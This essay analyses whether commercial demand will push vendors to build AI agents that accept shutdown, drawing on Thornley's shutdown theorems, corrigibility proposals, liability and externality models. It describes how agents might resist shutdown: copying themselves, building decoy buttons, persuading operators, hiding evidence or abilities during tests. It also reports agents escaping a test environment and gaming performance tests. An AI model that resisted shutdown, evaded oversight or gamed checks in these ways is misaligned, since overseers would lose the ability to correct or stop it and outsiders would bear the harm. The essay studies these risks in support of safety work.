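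Contracts can also limit the vendor's discretion by specifying forbidden uses in advance. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to a ban. Anthropic meant to offer flexibility, but the Department thought this would give Anthropic a role in approving military operations. A customer can plan around a fixed ban much more easily than around a phone call whose outcome it can't predict, so the two sides would do better to agree on exceptions beforehand.

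Another option is to let the vendor build new versions and the customer decide when to install them. The Department already had this arrangement, since it and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it. The California court noted that the government had not explained in the record why such tests would miss hidden biases. The tests might well miss a fault that appears only in rare situations, which is also why it is hard for a buyer to test whether an agent will always stop.

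Narrower stops would also do less damage than the June withdrawal did. A vendor that can block one type of request or one group of accounts can contain many faults without interrupting other customers.

Governments could share their power to stop a model by letting an outside party judge the danger. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government be able to block a model when third-party assessment finds its risks unacceptable, with safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Under rules like these, the government would have needed an outside assessment of the flaw in Fable 5 before it could order Anthropic to cut off anyone's access.

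## Whether demand for stop buttons produces agents that do not resist shutdown

The last premise of the commercial argument is that customers pay for agents that would not resist being halted, not just for external controls such as a way to end the process. If customers want only the controls, vendors could earn a lot from stop buttons without making any agent less likely to resist.

### Whether alignment work pays for itself

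AE Studio argued in 2024 that some techniques for making AI safer also make it more capable, so companies will adopt them for profit. Its main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. RLHF made models less toxic and much more useful. The leading AI companies all adopted it, and AE Studio suspects they did so mainly to keep up with each other.

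AE Studio's 2025 essay listed ten further examples. In one, developers made a model more accurate at maths by giving it feedback on each step of its reasoning. The list supports the general idea of a negative tax, but none of the ten techniques is about letting people switch a system off. One of them reduces the loss of abilities during RLHF, so even RLHF, the best example of a negative tax, makes models worse at some things.

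A commenter on the 2024 post replied that "alignment tax" has several meanings, including how much alignment work reduces an AI system's usefulness on average and how much harder it is to build a safe transformative AI (one powerful enough to transform society) than a dangerous one. The tax can be negative in the first sense and positive in the second.

Suppose a dangerous transformative AI would cost 100 to build and a safe one 150, and alignment research makes each 30 cheaper. The research has paid for itself, but the dangerous AI still costs 50 less than the safe one. AE Studio accepted this distinction between research that pays for itself and research that narrows the gap, but replied that it was looking for techniques so useful that anyone trying to build the most capable AI would have to adopt the safe version.

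Training agents to follow instructions might also make them accept shutdown. Customers want agents that do as they are told, and "stop" is an instruction, so a vendor that trains its agent to be obedient may get much of this property without training for it separately. This is probably the best argument that demand for stop buttons produces agents that do not resist shutdown. However, customers also want agents that finish difficult tasks, and in tests of shutdown compliance, agents that kept working often wrote that the task came first. Training for both could produce an agent that stops when little is at stake but keeps working when it has nearly finished something important.

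In its 2024 post, AE Studio was more excited about systems that take other people's interests into account than about methods aimed at oversight and control. The post didn't claim that shutdownability in particular would be profitable.

### What shutdownability asks beyond an off switch

An off switch is enough to make a system stoppable if the system can't interfere with it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing AI, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and has no way to prevent it, so they can stop it whenever they want. An agent that knows about its off switch and can disable it might resist shutdown, depending on its goals.

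An agent could also copy itself to another server, build a decoy button, talk its operator out of pressing the real one, or hide whatever would make the operator want to press it. A customer who tested the button would not detect the last two tactics, because the button would still work.

Researchers have proposed standards that go further than Thornley's. Thorstad describes one that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015 for "corrigible" agents, which let people correct them. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), Potham and Harms propose making corrigibility an AI system's only goal.

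| Standard | What it asks of the agent |
|---|---|
| A working off switch | Nothing, as long as the agent can't interfere |
| Thornley's shutdownability | Stop when told to, don't try to prevent or cause the order, and otherwise work competently |
| Corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues define it | Accept changes as well as shutdown, don't deceive or manipulate the programmers, repair broken safety measures, and stay correctable as the system develops |
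| Corrigibility as the only goal | Do everything for the sake of helping a chosen person understand, correct and control it |

The standards differ in how much they would annoy customers. In Potham and Harms's example, a system told to maximise a company's profits first asks about the timescale and which methods are acceptable, and it seeks advice before doing anything irreversible. Customers might reject such an agent for asking so many questions, even if they liked that it would never resist shutdown. Thornley's standard doesn't require the agent to ask anything.

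### Why a useful agent might resist

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proves three theorems about why it is hard to make an agent both useful and shutdownable. The theorems describe agents in terms of preferences. In this sense, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, whether or not it has feelings.

An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop people pressing it, or try to get them to press it. One theorem shows that an agent whose choices meet some fairly ordinary conditions of consistency will try to prevent the button being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers what happens after shutdown.

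An agent with no preference about the button would be safe, but another theorem shows that useful agents will rarely lack such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers to discover more of them. It can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two. If either run had one more fact, the agent would prefer that run. Each short run can therefore be tied with at most one long run, so the agent is indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a reason to influence the button.

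The remaining theorem concerns patience, an agent's willingness to give up something now for more later. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which is a low standard of patience for a useful agent. Suppose also that it gains nothing from an extra day in which it discovers no facts. It then prefers discovering no facts today and 101 tomorrow to discovering 50 today and being shut down before tomorrow's work begins. If it could prevent that shutdown by spending today on the button, it would give up today's 50 facts. A perfectly patient agent would give up 100 facts today for the 101 tomorrow. In general, the more patient the agent, the more it will give up to influence the button.

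This is a problem for the commercial argument because customers pay for patient agents. An agent that works on a migration for eight hours has to accept slow progress early on for a better result at the end. If Thornley is right, demand for agents that can handle long tasks gives vendors a reason to build agents with more to gain from staying on, and demand for stop buttons would have to outweigh that incentive.

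Thornley's theorems are mathematical, but whether real agents meet their conditions is an empirical question. Thorstad doubts that agents meet them after a person has asked them to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running, but no longer prefer this once someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that cares about what people want has a further reason to obey.

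A developer could also train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley worries that the dislike might be too narrow or too weak. If developers punish an agent for blocking access to the button, it may learn not to block access without learning not to build a decoy. Even a general dislike could be outweighed by an unusually good opportunity. Thorstad is more optimistic about how well training generalises and, in arguing against a different theorem, points out that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

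Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe. Customers worry about much smaller failures. An agent that would never endanger humanity could still ruin a database by ignoring a stop order for ten minutes to finish a migration.

### Agents that do not pay to keep running

Thornley has since proposed training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, while keeping their preferences between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a long run with five facts to a long run with four, but it would choose at random between a long run with five facts and a short run with one. Adding more facts to either run would not change this, whereas it would break an ordinary tie.

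An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley argues that a real agent need not choose this way, because it is almost never certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, it has some chance of being shut down early and some chance of being shut down late, so it can compare its options separately for each case.

In Thornley's example, with repaired tables in place of paperclips, resisting shutdown takes effort that would otherwise repair one table, but makes a late shutdown much more likely.

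| | Tables repaired if it shuts down early | Tables repaired if it shuts down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of tables resists shutdown. Thornley's agent ignores how likely early and late shutdown are. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more table whether shutdown comes early or late. The same reasoning applies whenever resisting uses up something the agent could have spent on its work, which Thornley expects to be true almost always.

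Thornley argues that the agent stays useful because it acts like a person who is certain they cannot change when they will die. Such a person would still save money and finish long projects. Similarly, the agent can give up $1 now for $3 later because it considers what happens if it is still running. It can also protect itself from crashes and accidents, since only a shutdown signal counts as the end of a run.

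But a person who believed this would also take terrible risks. Thornley describes an agent that can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and that earns another $100 if it is still running afterwards. The chance that it is still running is 99% if it works honestly and 1% if it steals, so honesty earns $100 on average and theft $3. The agent steals anyway, because theft brings in $1 more than honesty whether or not the agent is shut down. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down, since it doesn't resist, and retrain it to value obeying the law. That is a good reply if the main fear is an agent nobody can correct. It is less comforting to the customer whose agent committed the theft, and a vendor would have to find many such problems before selling the agent.

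Thorstad objects that indifference to the length of a run can make an agent much less productive. In a simple grid game, an agent has two moves to collect coins but can press a button that gives it three more moves. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects every coin. Thornley's agent, choosing between games of fixed lengths, presses it only some of the time, and its loss grows with the number of coins it could have reached. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in similar games and reported nearly the best possible usefulness, but Thorstad points out that they compared each result with the best one for a game of the same length, so their score leaves out the loss from not pressing the button.

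The objection may matter less for commercial agents. The database company decides how long its agent runs and doesn't want the agent to prolong its own run. Ignoring the risk of being switched off for bad behaviour seems a more serious defect in a product. No one yet knows how much the training would reduce a commercial agent's performance, and the profit from selling the agent depends heavily on this.

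### Why the market may supply too little

Even if Thornley's method works, there are three grounds for thinking the market won't give vendors enough reason to use it.

Today's customers can usually end an agent's process from outside, so they gain little from an agent that wouldn't resist shutdown. This seems largely true of agents on a company's own servers, but there are exceptions. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment. Still, a typical customer has never had an agent escape and is unlikely to pay much to prevent it.

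The worst harms from an agent that resists shutdown would also fall mostly on people other than the customer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Suppose the agent gets around its controls in one task in 100,000 and does 1,000,000 worth of damage, of which the customer suffers 1%. Preventing this is worth 10 per task to everyone combined, but only 0.1 to the customer. If prevention costs the vendor 2 per task, it is worth doing, but no customer will pay for it.

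Some harm clearly falls on outsiders, since Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer when OpenAI's agents attacked it. The conclusion depends on how large and how frequent the harm is, and estimates of both are very uncertain. If the customer suffered half of the damage, preventing it would be worth 5 per task to them, and a vendor that captured 40% of that value would break even.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, presents an economic model of a similar problem. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the real work. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the greater the chance of a loss that affects everyone.

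Market prices restrain the agents somewhat. When the agents divert capacity, firms need fewer workers to complement the remaining useful AI work, so wages fall. Lower wages make each further unit of useful AI work more profitable, and because the agents also value profit, they divert less than they otherwise would. But a single firm has little effect on the chance of the shared loss, so each firm ignores its own contribution to it. Firms can therefore install too much AI in the version with one industry. Pinter also constructs a two-industry case in which one industry installs too little.

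In Pinter's model, firms can also pay for verification that makes their agents divert less computing. If every firm spends more on it, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still leave people better off, but firms acting alone have too little reason to make it. The same worry applies to shutdownability, though the model doesn't include shutdown. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, their central estimates implied fairly little diversion and little extra risk for now.

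Competition is the remaining reason for doubt. Programmers' dislike of permission prompts suggests that rivals can gain customers by selling agents that interrupt less. But a shutdownable agent need not interrupt anyone, so competition threatens shutdownability only if training agents to be shutdownable takes time or makes them perform worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Thornley has a related worry that if shutdownable agents are not also useful, developers may build useful agents that are not shutdownable.

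### Whether customers will need it more as agents improve

One reply is that customers will care more as agents become more capable. An agent with wide permissions and hours of unsupervised time has more ways around an outside control, so the control depends more on the agent not trying to evade it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for agents, cites 2025 measurements by the research group METR. The length of the tasks that agents could complete half the time was doubling about every seven months, and more recent data suggested every four. This trend doesn't show what agents would do to avoid shutdown, but it supports the claim that they will work alone for longer.

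The earlier model gives a rough estimate of how often agents must evade stops before a vendor profits from preventing it. A stop saves the customer with 3,000 at risk about 103 per task, before the cost of monitoring the agent. If the agent evades 1% of attempted stops, the customer loses about 1 of that 103. A vendor that captures a fifth of the customer's gain from shutdownability, and pays 2 per task to provide it, breaks even only when agents without it evade almost 10% of stops. For a customer with 5,000 at risk, the break-even rate is about 6%.

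Private demand therefore grows with the stakes, as the reply predicts, but it may arrive late. At an evasion rate of 10%, the customer with 3,000 at risk would still gain about 28 per task from the agent and would keep buying it. At that rate, agents would be evading many stops, and some of the harm would fall on people who never bought an agent.

Customers worried about an agent resisting shutdown could also narrow its permissions, buy better monitoring from a security firm, or keep it on a machine with no internet connection. Each of these would reduce what they'd pay for an agent that doesn't resist. Demand could stay low even when the need is great, because an agent that can evade a stop may also be able to hide that ability during a test.

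### Making someone pay for the harm

Another reply is that the law can make companies pay for harm to outsiders. In the example of 1,000,000 in damage, third parties suffer 990,000, or 9.9 per task on average. If courts made the vendor pay all of this, it would be willing to spend 2 per task on prevention. Making the customer pay could also work, because the customer would then look for a safer agent. Tsoy also considers making the AI provider liable for accidents, and finds that the result is much like that of the version in which only the provider's customers bear the costs.

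This works only if courts can identify who caused the harm. If they succeed in one case in ten, the vendor expects to pay about 1 per task, and accepting the lawsuits is cheaper than preventing the harm. Courts would need to succeed in about one case in five to make prevention worthwhile. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal study of advanced AI, concludes that unless the law changes significantly, developers are unlikely to be liable for various harms that arise from many agents interacting, because causation is so hard to show. An agent that copies itself to other people's servers could be difficult to trace for the same reason.

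Liability also fails when the company can't pay. The same study finds little evidence that major AI developers would be unable to pay ordinary claims, so tracing the harm seems to be the bigger obstacle in those cases. But no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, argues that developers could earn trillions from AI that might cause human extinction, and would not be held liable if it did. The expert expects them to underinvest in safety "because of privatized profits but socialized harms". This is one person's opinion, but the reasoning is hard to dispute, because no one would be left to sue the developer after an extinction.

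Minimum standards avoid the need to trace each harm afterwards. In Tsoy's model of ordinary AI errors, requiring a minimum level of safety increases investment in safety, but a strict requirement cuts profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. A standard for shutdownability would also need a good test of whether an agent resists shutdown.

### Who makes the commercial case

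Some recent work comes close to arguing that corrigible agents will sell better. AE Studio perhaps comes closest in a 2025 essay, arguing that aligned AI will become the competitive choice once trustworthy decisions have commercial value. It compares alignment to the F-16, a fighter whose light design looked naive to military leaders until it outperformed heavier aircraft. But the essay is about alignment in general, and AE Studio also asks the government for grants, computing credits and preferential contracts to encourage adoption, so it evidently doesn't expect customer demand to be enough yet.

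Potham and Harms defend corrigibility itself as a way to keep powerful AI under human control. Their case does not rest on what customers would pay, so it does not show that vendors would profit from building corrigible agents.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) makes a more explicit economic argument, but for robustness rather than corrigibility. It proposes a market in which agents must pass robustness tests to qualify for each tier of work. Greater capability alone doesn't qualify an agent for a higher tier, so investing in robustness becomes the way to earn more. This incentive exists only if there is demand for work at every tier, and it may fail in a new market or one with a single dominant buyer.

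Shutdownability could become profitable in the same way if customers, insurers or regulators refused wide permissions to any agent that had not passed a test of whether it resists shutdown. The database company could adopt such a rule for its production database immediately. Losing one customer would matter little to a vendor, but it would have a strong reason to train for the test if most of its large customers adopted the rule.
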